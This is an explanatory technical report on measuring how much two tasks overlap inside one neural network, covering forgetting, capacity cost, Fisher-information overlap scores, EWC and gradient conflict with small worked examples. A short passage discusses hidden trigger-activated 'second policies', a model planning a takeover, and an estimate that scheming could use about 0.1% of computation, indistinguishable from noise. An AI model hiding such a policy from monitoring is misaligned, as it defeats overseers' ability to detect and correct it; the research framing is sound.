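# Measuring how much two tasks overlap inside one neural network

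## What it means for two tasks to overlap in one network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training sets so that the function gives the desired outputs. One network can learn several tasks. In this report, a task is a distribution of inputs together with the outputs the network should learn to give for them. For example, naming the animal in a photograph is one task, and telling day from night in the same photographs is another. Two tasks overlap when they use the same parts of the network. Overlap can let one task help or damage the other. To measure it, researchers can examine the adjustable numbers, examine the network's internal activity while it runs, or switch off parts of the network to see which task the network then does worse on.

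### How a network learns, and how it forgets

The adjustable numbers are called weights, and a network arranges them in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and usually passes each sum through a simple fixed function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each result is the activation of one unit (or neuron), and the list of activations becomes the input of the next layer. The last layer's activations are the output. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a layer's representation of a set of inputs as the matrix of its activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit.

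Training uses a number called the loss to measure how wrong the network is. The loss is often the squared difference between output and target, averaged over the inputs of the task. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. For example, a network with a single weight w = 1 might output w times its input. On the input 2 with target 6, it outputs 2, so the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16 and the gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. Subtracting 0.05 times the gradient moves w to 1.8, which raises the output to 3.6 and lowers the loss to 5.76.

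A network can learn two tasks jointly, with examples of both mixed throughout training, or sequentially, learning the first task and then the second with no further examples of the first. Sequential training tends to damage performance on the first task. Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed simple networks losing most of what they had learned after even a little training on new data. These results contradicted a 1986 guess by Hinton and colleagues, recounted in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), that the damage might be mild because the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on the old one.

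Interference is the loss of performance on one task caused by the network also learning another. Forgetting is interference in sequential training, measured as the rise in error on the first task after the network learns the second. Transfer is the opposite of interference, an improvement on one task caused by having learned another. Capacity means the limited resources with which a network can fit tasks: its weights, its units, or the directions in its activation space. (A direction is a fixed mixture of a layer's units. A layer of 100 units has room for 100 independent mixtures.)

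### Three things called overlap

Saying that two tasks overlap in a network can mean three things. The same weights may matter to both tasks, so that changing those weights changes the outputs on both. The same patterns of activity may occur during both. Or the same computation may serve both, meaning that the same steps lead from input to output, regardless of which units carry them out. These meanings are easy to confuse because a network that reuses a mechanism for two tasks will often show all three kinds of overlap.

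Toy networks can separate them. In each row of the table below, a hidden unit (one between input and output) copies an input number by multiplying it by a weight of 1. A fixed operation, either doubling or squaring, then turns the copy into an answer. The two tasks have separate outputs. The last column leaves out the copying step, which is common to all the rows.

| Hidden units | Task A | Task B | Same weights? | Same activity? | Same computation? |
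|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Double a positive number | Square a negative number | Yes | No | No |
| Two, one for each of two input numbers | Double the first number of a pair | Square the second number of the same pair | No | Yes | No |
| Two, one for each of two input numbers | Double x, given the pair (x, 0) | Double x, given the pair (0, x) | No | No | Yes |

In the first row, both tasks depend on one weight. Raising it from 1 to 1.1 moves the answer to 3 from 6 to 6.6, and the answer to −3 from 9 to 10.89. Yet the unit's activation is positive on every input of task A and negative on every input of task B, so no activation occurs in both. In the second row, the input (3, 4) produces the activations (3, 4) in both tasks, but the first unit's weight affects only task A and the second unit's weight only task B. The third row has two copies of one procedure, with activations (3, 0)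 in one task and (0, 3) in the other. Sharing a computation in this sense saves no room, because the network contains it twice.

Such gaps also arise outside toy examples. Klabunde and colleagues point out that similar activations can lead to different outputs, and different activations to similar outputs. *Representation biases* (2025) discusses an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which is a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate result is an encrypted version of the one in the ordinary calculation. A network that worked this way could run the same computation for two tasks under two different keys, and its activity on one would look unrelated to its activity on the other. The method is generally too slow for practical use, which may be part of the reason real networks use simpler formats.

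### Why overlap has no fixed sign

When two tasks have a high overlap score, learning one can both help with learning the other and interfere with what was learned before. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) had people and networks learn a rule-based task A, then a task B, and then face A again. When the tasks were similar, both people and networks benefited more from A while learning B, but did worse when they returned to A. In the networks, this happened because they built on their representation of A to learn B, which sped up learning but overwrote that representation.

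More similarity does not always cause more interference, though. In the network model of *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, the network learned two tasks faster when they used identical input dimensions and had similar structures, in effect treating them as one task. Dimensions that were similar but not identical caused interference. When the dimensions were orthogonal, whether the structures matched made no difference.

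*Flexible Multi-task Networks by Learning Parameter Allocation* (2019) describes an experiment that jointly trained a small network of four components on two artificial tasks, whose relatedness the experimenters could set. In one version, both tasks used all four components. In the other, each task had two components to itself. Sharing components helped when the tasks were almost the same and hurt when they were unrelated.

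Sharing a network can help one task and hurt the other. *Learning Sparse Sharing Architectures for Multiple Tasks* (2019) pairs recognizing names in text with a made-up task, predicting each word's position in its sentence. A small network trained on each task alone scored 71.05 on names and 99.21 on positions. With a fully shared module, the score on names dropped to 61.62, while the score on positions rose slightly to 99.50. When each task used only part of the module, and the parts could overlap, the scores were 71.46 and 99.45. So any single number for the overlap of these two tasks would have to represent both a loss of more than nine points on names and a small gain on positions.

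How much room the network has also matters. Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, treats the shared part of a network as a channel that can carry at most C bits of information about the input. Write Z for what comes out of the channel, Y₁ and Y₂ for the correct answers to the two tasks, I for the information that one quantity carries about another, and H for entropy, the uncertainty of a quantity in bits. Then

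I(Z; Y₁) + I(Z; Y₂) ≤ C + TC, where TC = H(Y₁) + H(Y₂) − H(Y₁, Y₂).

TC, the total correlation, measures how redundant the answers are. Suppose each task has a yes-or-no answer, with yes and no equally likely, so that each answer is worth one bit, and the channel carries one bit. If the answers are unrelated, TC is 0 and the channel can supply at most one of the two bits the tasks need. If the answers always agree, their joint entropy is 1, so TC is 1 and the bound rises to 2, which means a single bit can serve both tasks completely. With a two-bit channel, even the unrelated tasks fit. The inequality limits what any network could do with such a channel, though a particular training run may do worse.

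Extra capacity in a shared module can prevent transfer between tasks. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) considers k linear regression tasks that share a module, each of which needs only one dimension of the module's output. If the module has k or more dimensions, the tasks don't have to share any of them, and no two tasks transfer to each other, but if the module is too small, the tasks interfere.

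### Forgetting and capacity cost are different things

A network that forgets one task when it is then trained on another can still have the capacity for both. Van de Ven and colleagues give the standard argument, which is that the same network can learn both tasks when their examples are interleaved, so the order of training causes the forgetting. Concluding from the forgetting alone that the network had no room for both tasks is probably the most common mistake in this area.

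Methods for reducing forgetting support the same conclusion. McCaffary (2021), in *Towards Continual Task Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, reviews elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights that matter most to an earlier task. It adds no weights to the network and performs well on some sequences of image tasks and Atari games, but it fails when a network has to learn new classes one after another. Momeni and Liu (2025), in *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning*, report that methods built on large pretrained models match the accuracy of joint training on text and image classification.

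A task has a capacity cost when it does worse under joint training than it would alone in the same network, because the other task takes up capacity it could have used. The order of training does not cause this loss. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) calculates the loss exactly for a case in which several regression tasks share a layer of N directions. Each task needs a series of features of decreasing importance, and no two tasks share a feature. The best possible layer keeps the N features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's variance.

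Suppose one task makes up 95% of the training data and another makes up 5%, and the j-th feature of each has variance 1/j². The first five utilities are 0.95, 0.238, 0.106, 0.059 and 0.038 for the common task, and the first two are 0.05 and 0.0125 for the rare task. With four directions, the common task gets all of them, so the rare task learns nothing and doesn't raise the common task's error. With five, the rare task's first feature (0.05) gets the last direction because it has a higher utility than the common task's fifth (0.038). The common task loses a feature that it would have kept on its own, and its error rises by 1/25 = 0.04, against a total variance of about 1.64. These two tasks have no features in common and neither came first in training, so low overlap doesn't guarantee that one task will have little effect on the other's error.

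The pattern holds in language models too, at least for small artificial tasks. Huang and colleagues inserted two such tasks into ordinary text at controlled frequencies, then trained models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on it. Only the larger models learned tasks that appeared rarely.

A comparison of scores does not directly show how much performance is lost to limited capacity, for two reasons. First, joint training can fall short for reasons other than lack of room. In the name-recognition experiment, the shared module could serve both tasks, as the result with partial sharing shows, yet full sharing lowered the score on one of them by more than nine points. Second, joint training has an advantage beyond avoiding forgetting. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, split an image dataset at random into four equal chunks, trained a network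 on one chunk after another and stored a copy after each. They then trained a simple classifier on the pooled activations of all the copies, so that nothing the network had learned could be lost. A network that saw all the chunks so far at every stage still did better. Their explanation is that some features are useful only when a network sees different data side by side. They acknowledge that the stored copies are an imperfect stand-in for a single network with perfect memory, but the gap appeared consistently. How far sequential training falls short of joint training is therefore a poor measure of forgetting, and it is safer to compare the error on the first task before and after training on the second.

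The capacity a task takes up also matters for concealed behavior. A second policy is a way of behaving that differs from a network's main behavior and appears only in some circumstances. The trigger is the feature of the input that switches it on. Some arguments about deceptive AI models assume that a hidden disposition uses some of the model's resources. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a network short of computation could plan a takeover only by making less precise predictions elsewhere. *Scheming AIs* (2023) roughly estimates that scheming might take ten steps in a network that performs up to 10,000 serial steps per input. That is about 0.1% of the computation, which could easily be indistinguishable from noise. Neither the argument nor the estimate is based on a measurement.

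### A network with two weights

Exact definitions are easier to check on a network small enough to solve by hand. The one used from here on comes from the setting of Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, cut down to two weights. The model is f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at zero. Each of the two tasks consists of a single input of length 1 and a target:

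- Task A has the input a = (1, 0) and the target y_A.
- Task B has the input b = (cos θ, sin θ) and the target y_B, where θ is the angle between the two inputs.

The loss on each task is the squared error, (w·a − y_A)² or (w·b − y_B)². We assume that some weight vector w\* satisfies both targets, so that y_A = w\*·a and y_B = w\*·b. This rules out tasks that contradict each other, for which, as *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) notes, forgetting the old task might be an improvement. It also means the capacity cost is zero at every angle, so any forgetting in the example comes only from the order of training.

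If we draw the weights as points in a plane, each task's solutions form a straight line, and w\* lies on both lines. Running gradient descent on one task until the error is zero moves the weights to the nearest point on that task's line. Because the loss on task A is zero after the network learns A, forgetting is the loss on A after the network then learns B. Evron and colleagues average the loss over all the tasks seen so far, which for two tasks gives half this figure.

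*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) derives bounds on forgetting for a more general version of this set-up, again with tasks that one solution can satisfy. Linear results also carry over to very wide networks in a regime where the output changes almost linearly with the weights. Ordinary networks can depart from that regime, so although the example makes the measures exact, it cannot establish how well they work in practice. The example's only adjustable parameter is θ. At 0° the two inputs are the same, and at 90° the answer to task A depends only on the first weight and the answer to task B only on the second.

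## Fisher information: whether two tasks depend on the same weights

A network depends on a weight for a task if a small change to that weight alters the network's outputs on the task. The Fisher information matrix measures this sensitivity for every weight and every pair of weights. If two tasks are sensitive to the same weights, training on one may disturb the other, so several measures of overlap compare the two tasks' Fisher matrices.

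### The matrix and its diagonal

The definition applies to networks that output probabilities. Write p(y|x) for the probability that the network gives to the output y on the input x, and g for the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to the weights. Then

F = E[g gᵀ],

where the average E runs over the task's inputs x and, for each input, over outputs y sampled from the network's own predictions. The entry in row i and column j is the average of gᵢgⱼ. A small change δ to the weights shifts the network's output distribution by about ½ δᵀFδ. The unit here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

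To get a probability from the two-weight network in the previous section, we can treat its output, w·x, as the center of a bell curve. If the curve has variance ½, then −log p(y|x) is the squared error plus a constant. The gradient g is 2(y − w·x)x up to sign, and (y − w·x)² averages ½, so F = 2xxᵀ. For task A, with the input (1, 0), F has a 2 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Moving the first weight by 0.1 away from A's solution raises the loss by ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.01, and moving the second weight doesn't raise it.

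In this example F equals the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. In other networks the two agree only near a minimum of the loss. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) gives this agreement as one reason for using Fisher information. Another is that F requires only first derivatives, which take little computation.

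The full matrix is usually too big to store. One network in *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) has 478,410 weights, which is small by current standards, but its Fisher matrix would have about 229 billion entries. Most researchers therefore keep only the diagonal, which contains the average of gᵢ² for each weight. This ignores how changes to two weights might reinforce or cancel each other.

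Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the penalty on changes to important weights mentioned earlier, comes from Kirkpatrick and colleagues and uses this diagonal to measure importance. After the network has learned task A and reached the weights w_A, it trains on task B with the loss

L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − w_A,ᵢ)²,

where Fᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry for task A and λ sets how strongly to protect A.

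### Different estimators give different answers

The definition averages over outputs that the network predicts. Many implementations use the correct answers from the training data instead, which gives the empirical Fisher. Suppose a network chooses between two classes by turning a single score into a probability, and it gives the correct class a probability of 0.9. The true Fisher information about the score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the empirical version is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. The true value is 9 times larger here, and 99 times larger at a probability of 0.99. In the two-weight network, the error is zero once the network has learned the task, so the empirical Fisher is also zero, and by that measure neither weight matters.

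A cruder version adds up the gradients of a batch of examples before squaring. If two examples have gradients of 1 and −1 for some weight, their squares add up to 2, but the square of their sum is 0. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, notes that popular software libraries compute the Fisher information this way, so it is probably the most common version in research on sequential training.

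Van de Ven compared the estimators by using each one in EWC. On an easy sequence of digit-recognition tasks, all of them reached about 99% accuracy, against 85.4% without EWC. On a harder sequence, which divides ten classes of small photographs into five tasks, the results differed:

| How the Fisher diagonal was estimated | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Exactly, on all training examples | 84.91 |
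| Exactly, on 500 examples | 84.57 |
| One sampled output per example | 83.77 |
| Empirical | 83.28 |
| Empirical, in batches of 128 | 83.38 |
| No EWC | 69.53 |

These results use the best λ in each case, and the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. Van de Ven recommends saving computation by using fewer examples while keeping the calculation on each one exact. The choice of estimator may matter more for measuring overlap than these accuracies suggest. EWC can compensate for a Fisher estimate of the wrong overall size by adjusting λ, but nothing compensates for errors in how the estimate ranks the weights. All the estimators also average over inputs, so a rare trigger may barely affect the estimates.

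Li and colleagues tested a substitute that takes even less computation. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, already keeps a running average of squared batch gradients for every weight. In six experimental settings covering five applications of the Fisher diagonal, this average worked about as well as the diagonal itself. In EWC on a sequence of ten image tasks, it gave 75.3% accuracy, against 76.0% with the usual estimate, but accuracy fell to 61.5% when they didn't rescale the average first. If a network learned two tasks jointly, however, the average combines gradients from both, so it can't provide a separate Fisher estimate for each.

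### An overlap score from 0 to 1

To turn two Fisher matrices into a single score, Kirkpatrick and colleagues first divide each matrix by its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. Both matrices then have a trace of 1, so a task doesn't count for more merely because its gradients are larger. Next they compute a squared distance between the scaled matrices F₁ and F₂,

d² = ½ tr(F₁ + F₂ − 2(F₁F₂)^½),

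where tr is the trace and (F₁F₂)^½ is the matrix whose square is F₁F₂. The overlap is 1 − d². Because both traces are 1, this simplifies to tr((F₁F₂)^½). The score is 1 if the original matrices are multiples of each other and 0 if the tasks depend on entirely separate directions in weight space.

If both matrices are diagonal, with entries f₁ᵢ and f₂ᵢ, the square root applies to each entry separately and the overlap is

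Σᵢ √(f₁ᵢ f₂ᵢ).

For example, suppose task A has the scaled entries (0.9, 0.1) and task B has (0.1, 0.9). The overlap is √0.09 + √0.09 = 0.6, which is high for two tasks that rely mostly on different weights. Other researchers use the cosine between the two diagonals, which here is 0.18/0.82 ≈ 0.22. Scores from different formulas are therefore not comparable.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the score to test whether a network trained with EWC uses separate weights for different tasks. They made the tasks from MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, by shuffling some of the pixels in a fixed random order for each task. The network had six hidden layers of 100 units. When they shuffled only a central square of 8 × 8 pixels, the overlap between two tasks was high in every layer. When they shuffled a square of 26 × 26 pixels, which is most of the image, the overlap was low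 in the early layers and higher near the output. This makes sense because the two tasks had very different inputs but the same ten digits as answers.

The result is a reasonable first check that the score behaves as expected. It doesn't show that the score predicts interference, because the experiment didn't compare overlap with forgetting across many pairs of tasks. During training on the second task, EWC also penalizes changes to weights that matter for the first, so the pattern may differ in networks trained without it.

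### What the diagonal leaves out

In the two-weight network, dividing by the trace turns the Fisher matrices of tasks A and B into aaᵀ and bbᵀ. Their product has a single nonzero eigenvalue, cos²θ. (The eigenvalues of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches special directions, and their sum is the trace.) The square root of the product has the eigenvalue |cos θ| instead, so the overlap is |cos θ|. It is 1 when the inputs are the same, 0.5 at 60° and 0 at 90°. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also give a second formula for d², based on the difference between the square roots of the two matrices, but the two formulas agree only if multiplying the matrices in either order gives the same product. The second formula is missing a square, and even with the square restored it would make the overlap cos²θ, or 0.25 at 60°.

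The scaled diagonals are (1, 0) for task A and (cos²θ, sin²θ) for task B, so the diagonal score is also |cos θ|. This agreement is an accident of the coordinates. Rotate both inputs so that task A has the input x₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and task B has x₂ = (1, −1)/√2. The inputs are still at right angles, and the scaled matrices are

- task A: rows (½, ½) and (½, ½)
- task B: rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½).

The full overlap is 0, but both diagonals are (½, ½), so the diagonal score is ½ + ½ = 1. The tasks differ only in the sign of the off-diagonal entries, which the diagonal approximation ignores. Learning B raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount. These changes cancel on A's input, so the network forgets nothing. The usual approximation can therefore show complete sharing between two tasks that don't interfere.

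Discarding the off-diagonal entries can make this score too high but never too low. A Fisher matrix with a trace of 1 has the same mathematical form as the matrix that describes a quantum state, and the overlap is what physicists call the fidelity of two states, which never falls when off-diagonal entries are discarded. So if the diagonals are accurate, a low diagonal score implies a low full score, but when the diagonal score is high, the full score could be high or low.

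EWC has the same limitation. In the rotated example, task A's unscaled diagonal is (1, 1), so EWC penalizes weight changes equally in every direction. With λ = 2, the network would correct only half of its error on task B, even though correcting all of it couldn't harm task A. A penalty based on the full matrix would let the network learn B completely.

Off-diagonal entries can make up most of the Fisher matrix in trained networks too. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) reports a cosine of about 0.09 between a full Fisher matrix and its diagonal, so the diagonal accounts for less than 1% (about 0.09²) of the sum of the squared entries. In the same experiment, EWC forgot less than ordinary training but more than a version that used the full matrix.

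A compromise is to keep the interactions within each layer. *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018) approximates each layer's part of the matrix by a Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix out of two small ones. One small matrix describes the layer's inputs and the other describes the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 400 inputs and 400 outputs, this requires 320,000 numbers instead of 25.6 billion. In the rotated example, it would recover the full matrix exactly. It still leaves out interactions between layers, and it assumes that inputs and gradients vary independently.

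Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a different problem when they tested their own estimates. They trained an agent on a single Atari game, added random noise to its weights and measured its score. Noise that was larger in the weights with low Fisher information did less damage than noise spread evenly over all the weights, so the diagonal contained information about importance. But they also added noise only in directions that, according to the Fisher estimate, should have had no effect. This harmed the agent about as much as the noise that was larger in the low-Fisher weights. They concluded that the method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant. A low overlap score can therefore miss dependence on the same weights, especially when the changes to the weights are large.

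### Overlap and forgetting

Even an exact Fisher matrix isn't enough to predict forgetting. In *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, Störk (2026) derives the forgetting of task A as ½ ΔᵀΣΔ for a network in which only the last, linear layer learns. Here Δ is the change in the weights while the network learns task B, and Σ describes which directions A uses. For squared error, Σ is the Fisher matrix up to a constant. The overlap score compares the Fisher matrices of A and B but doesn't include Δ. In the two-weight network at θ = 0°, the overlap is 1, but a network that has learned A already solves B, so training on B doesn't change its weights and it forgets nothing.

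When all the layers learn, the matrix changes during training. Störk reports that predictions from the matrix measured at the start of training correlate with actual forgetting at only about 0.4 in deep networks. Averaging the curvature of A's loss along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones makes the formula exact again, but this requires the weights after training on B, and with those one could measure the forgetting directly.

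In *Toward Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Nguyen, Achille and colleagues (2019) tested a Fisher-based distance between tasks. They built 120 sequences of five two-class image tasks, trained networks on each sequence with methods designed to reduce forgetting, and added up the distances between neighboring tasks. On photographs, sequences with more dissimilar neighbors had slightly higher final errors, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.21 for the two methods tested. On handwritten digits, there was no significant correlation.

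They then kept the same five tasks and varied only their order, so that differences in difficulty couldn't affect the result. Most of the correlations between distance and error were not significant. The four significant ones ranged from −0.20 to −0.26, meaning that error was lower when consecutive tasks were more dissimilar. The total difficulty of the tasks, also estimated from Fisher information, was a much better predictor on photographs (0.86 and 0.69). This is fairly strong evidence against using Fisher distance as a general predictor of trouble. However, the experiment measured final error, which mixes forgetting with failure to learn the later tasks, and it considered only the distances between consecutive tasks.

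### Task2Vec and the prediction of transfer

The distance in that experiment came from Achille, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *Task2Vec*, who wanted to predict which pretrained network would work best on a new image task. Their method represents each task as a list of numbers:

1. Take a reference network that has already learned to classify a large collection of photographs, and retrain only its last layer on the task.
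2. Compute the Fisher diagonal for the earlier layers.
3. Average the entries within each filter, a group of weights that detects one pattern across the image.

Every task's list has the same length, however many classes the task has. The distance between two lists F_a and F_b is the cosine distance between F_a / (F_a + F_b) and F_b / (F_a + F_b), dividing entry by entry. The division prevents a few very sensitive filters from dominating the comparison. For the lists (100, 1) and (100, 3), it lowers the cosine similarity from 0.9998 to 0.87.

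Achille and colleagues found that these distances agreed well with biological classification when the tasks were to identify species. The distances were less useful for choosing a network, because a network trained on a very similar but simple task may not have learned enough to be useful. In a test with 50 tasks about plants and animals, choosing the network whose original task was closest gave an error 42.5% higher than the best possible choice. Always using a general-purpose network reduced this to 30.2%, and choosing by distance with a bonus for networks trained on more complex tasks reduced it to 10.0%.

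Task2Vec also differs somewhat from the overlap score of Kirkpatrick and colleagues in what it measures. It measures how two tasks would use the weights of a common reference network. A network that had learned both tasks might use its own weights differently.

### Fisher overlap in language models

*Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks* (2020) adapted Task2Vec to BERT, an early language model, using the diagonal of the empirical Fisher. Li and colleagues repeated the test on 22 datasets, predicting which dataset BERT should train on first to do better on another. The Fisher lists gave better predictions than preferring larger datasets, and lists made from Adam's running averages were better still. Computing the Fisher estimates took more than 14 hours, while loading the running averages took less than a tenth of a second.

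Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, avoids the diagonal approximation for the last layer of a language model, which turns activations into a score for each of the 128,256 words and word pieces in the model's vocabulary. The gradient for this layer is the product of the incoming activations and the errors in the predictions. This makes it possible to estimate the cosine between two full Fisher matrices without ever storing them. (In the two-weight network, this cosine would be cos²θ.)

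Sweeney tested the measure on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 kinds of text, using it to predict which of 24 others would be the most helpful to train on for each one. The Fisher measure picked the best one 45.7% of the time, against 4.2% for random guessing, and its rank correlation with the actual benefit was 0.47. Comparing only the activations did just as well, at 46.3%. The Fisher measure did better than activations in a second test, in which the prompts were identical and only the answer words varied, such as "Yes" and "No" or "True" and "False". The activations were the same for every task, so comparing them was no better than chance (20%), while the Fisher measure was right 66.7% of the time. Comparing only the errors did slightly better, at 72.2%.

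Many language models now learn new tasks through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains two small matrices whose product is added to them. *Collaborative and Efficient Fine-tuning* (2026) points out that Fisher-based lists are unsuitable here, because rescaling the two small matrices in opposite ways can change the Fisher matrix without changing their product or the network's behavior. Outside LoRA, too, the overlap score depends partly on how the network's weights are represented. With the earlier diagonals, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), storing the first weight at a tenth of its value and having the network multiply it by 10 makes the first entry of each diagonal 100 times larger. The overlap score rises from 0.60 to 0.97, although the network computes the same function.

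High overlap also has no agreed meaning. Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, applied the score of Kirkpatrick and colleagues to RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. They split the weight matrices into components ordered by size and measured how much the model's original training text and a later paraphrase-recognition task overlapped in each. Overlap was highest in the largest components and fell steadily as the components got smaller. They took high overlap as a sign that the new task could reuse a component.

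In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) treated high overlap as a warning against editing those weights. They wanted to make models that handle both images and text forget facts about particular people while still describing photographs correctly. For each person, they computed one Fisher diagonal from questions such as where the person lives, and another from questions about visible details such as hair color. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the cosine between the two was highest in the parts that process images. It was lower in the language model's attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and lowest in its MLP layers, which process each position separately. They concluded that the MLP layers were the safest to edit.

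Their editing experiments on another model, Qwen2.5-VL, support this only in part. Before editing, the model answered 84% of questions correctly about the people it was supposed to forget, and 83.4% about others. Editing MLP layers picked out by a separate causal test lowered these figures to 50% and 76.8%. Editing the same number of randomly chosen MLP layers lowered both to 0.7%, so the model had stopped working. Editing attention layers, despite their higher overlap, kept accuracy about other people at 76.5%, but the model forgot little (74%). The type of layer with the lowest overlap produced both the best edit and the worst. Part of the reason may be that Ko and colleagues measured overlap with visual questions, not with everything else the model needed to keep.

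## Gradient overlap: whether training on one task moves the other

Gradients give the direction in which training on a second task moves the weights, which the Fisher overlap score leaves out. The gradient of task B's loss determines the next training step on B, and the gradient of task A's loss determines how that step affects A. Comparing the two gradients takes little computation and predicts the effect of one small step well, but predicting the effect of a whole training run is much harder.

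### The effect of one small step

Write g_A and g_B for the gradients of the losses L_A and L_B at the current weights w. A step of gradient descent on task B changes the weights by −ηg_B, where η is the step size. Since g_A contains the rates of change of A's loss, a small weight change Δ alters that loss by about g_A·Δ. Substituting the step on B gives

L_A(w − ηg_B) − L_A(w) ≈ −η g_A·g_B.

The first-order approximation omits the curvature of A's loss. Adding ½ η² g_BᵀHg_B makes it exact, where H is Störk's average of that curvature along the step. This term contains η², so it shrinks faster than the first-order term as the step gets smaller.

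Suppose the inputs in the two-weight network are 60° apart and both targets are 1. With both weights at zero, g_A = (−2, 0) and g_B = (−1, −1.73), so g_A·g_B = 2. A step on B with η = 0.1 should therefore lower A's loss by 0.2. The step moves the weights to (0.1, 0.173), and A's loss falls by 0.19, from 1 to 0.81. The curvature term accounts for the 0.01 difference.

Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both gradients gives the gradient cosine, which is 0.5 in this example. A small enough step on B lowers A's loss if the cosine is positive and raises it if the cosine is negative. Researchers call the negative case gradient conflict. At zero, the step has no first-order effect, and any change comes from curvature. The cosine ignores the size of the gradients, so a weak conflict between large gradients can raise A's loss more than a strong conflict between small ones. In a large network,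 chance alone would also produce values near zero, since two random directions in a space of a million weights typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.001.

The cosine applies only to the current weights. In the two-weight network it is always cos θ or −cos θ, depending on whether the two errors have the same sign. At the weights (0.9, 0), both outputs are too low and the cosine is 0.5. At (1.1, 0), A's output is too high while B's is still too low, so the cosine is −0.5, although the tasks have not changed.

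At (1, 0) the network has learned A exactly, so g_A is zero, the cosine is undefined, and the first-order formula predicts no change in A's loss. But training on B until its error is zero moves the weights to (1.25, 0.433) and raises A's loss from 0 to 0.0625, an increase due entirely to curvature. At a joint minimum of the two losses, both gradients are zero, so they can't be used to measure how much the tasks share.

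*Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) found similar instability in networks of adjustable electrical resistors. The second task ranged from identical to the first to its exact opposite. At these extremes, the two tasks' gradients pointed in the same or opposite directions throughout training, and forgetting was greatest for opposite tasks. For tasks in between, the cosine varied more during training, partly because one gradient can be very small near a compromise solution.

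The cosine also depends on the inputs. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) compared gradient cosines with measured relationships between tasks in SIDER, a drug side-effect dataset in which every compound has a label for every task. The correlation was 0.94, but it fell as the two gradients were computed on sets that shared fewer compounds. The first-order formula still holds when the inputs differ, but the cosine then reflects differences between the inputs as well as between the tasks. This makes a second policy harder to study, because its inputs contain a trigger that ordinary inputs lack.

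In language models, gradients can help predict which questions a model will forget. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) selected questions whose gradients conflicted with the new training and ranked them by the strength of the conflict. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5 1.5B forgot 137 questions in the third with the strongest conflict and 4 in the third with the weakest. On a medical test, the counts were 113 and 37. A language model rarely gives a correct answer a probability of exactly 1, so a single question's gradient is usually not zero even when the model answers correctly. This is probably why gradients are useful here, even though they fail for a task that a small network has learned perfectly.

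### From single gradients to subspaces

Researchers describe a task over more than one moment of training by collecting its gradients over many inputs or steps and keeping the main directions, which span the task's gradient subspace. Two subspaces can align in some directions and differ in others, so comparing them requires measuring several angles between them.

The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, but using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen in the same subspace. The angles can be calculated from two matrices, U_A and U_B, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the respective subspaces. The singular values of U_AᵀU_B, which are the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes, are the cosines of the principal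 angles.

For two subspaces with r dimensions each, Störk uses the normalized overlap

‖U_AᵀU_B‖² / r,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This is the average of the squared cosines. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 if every direction in one is at right angles to every direction in the other.

Suppose a network has three weights. Task A's subspace contains the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and task B's contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.866). Then U_AᵀU_B has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), so the principal angles are 0° and 60° and the overlap is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625.

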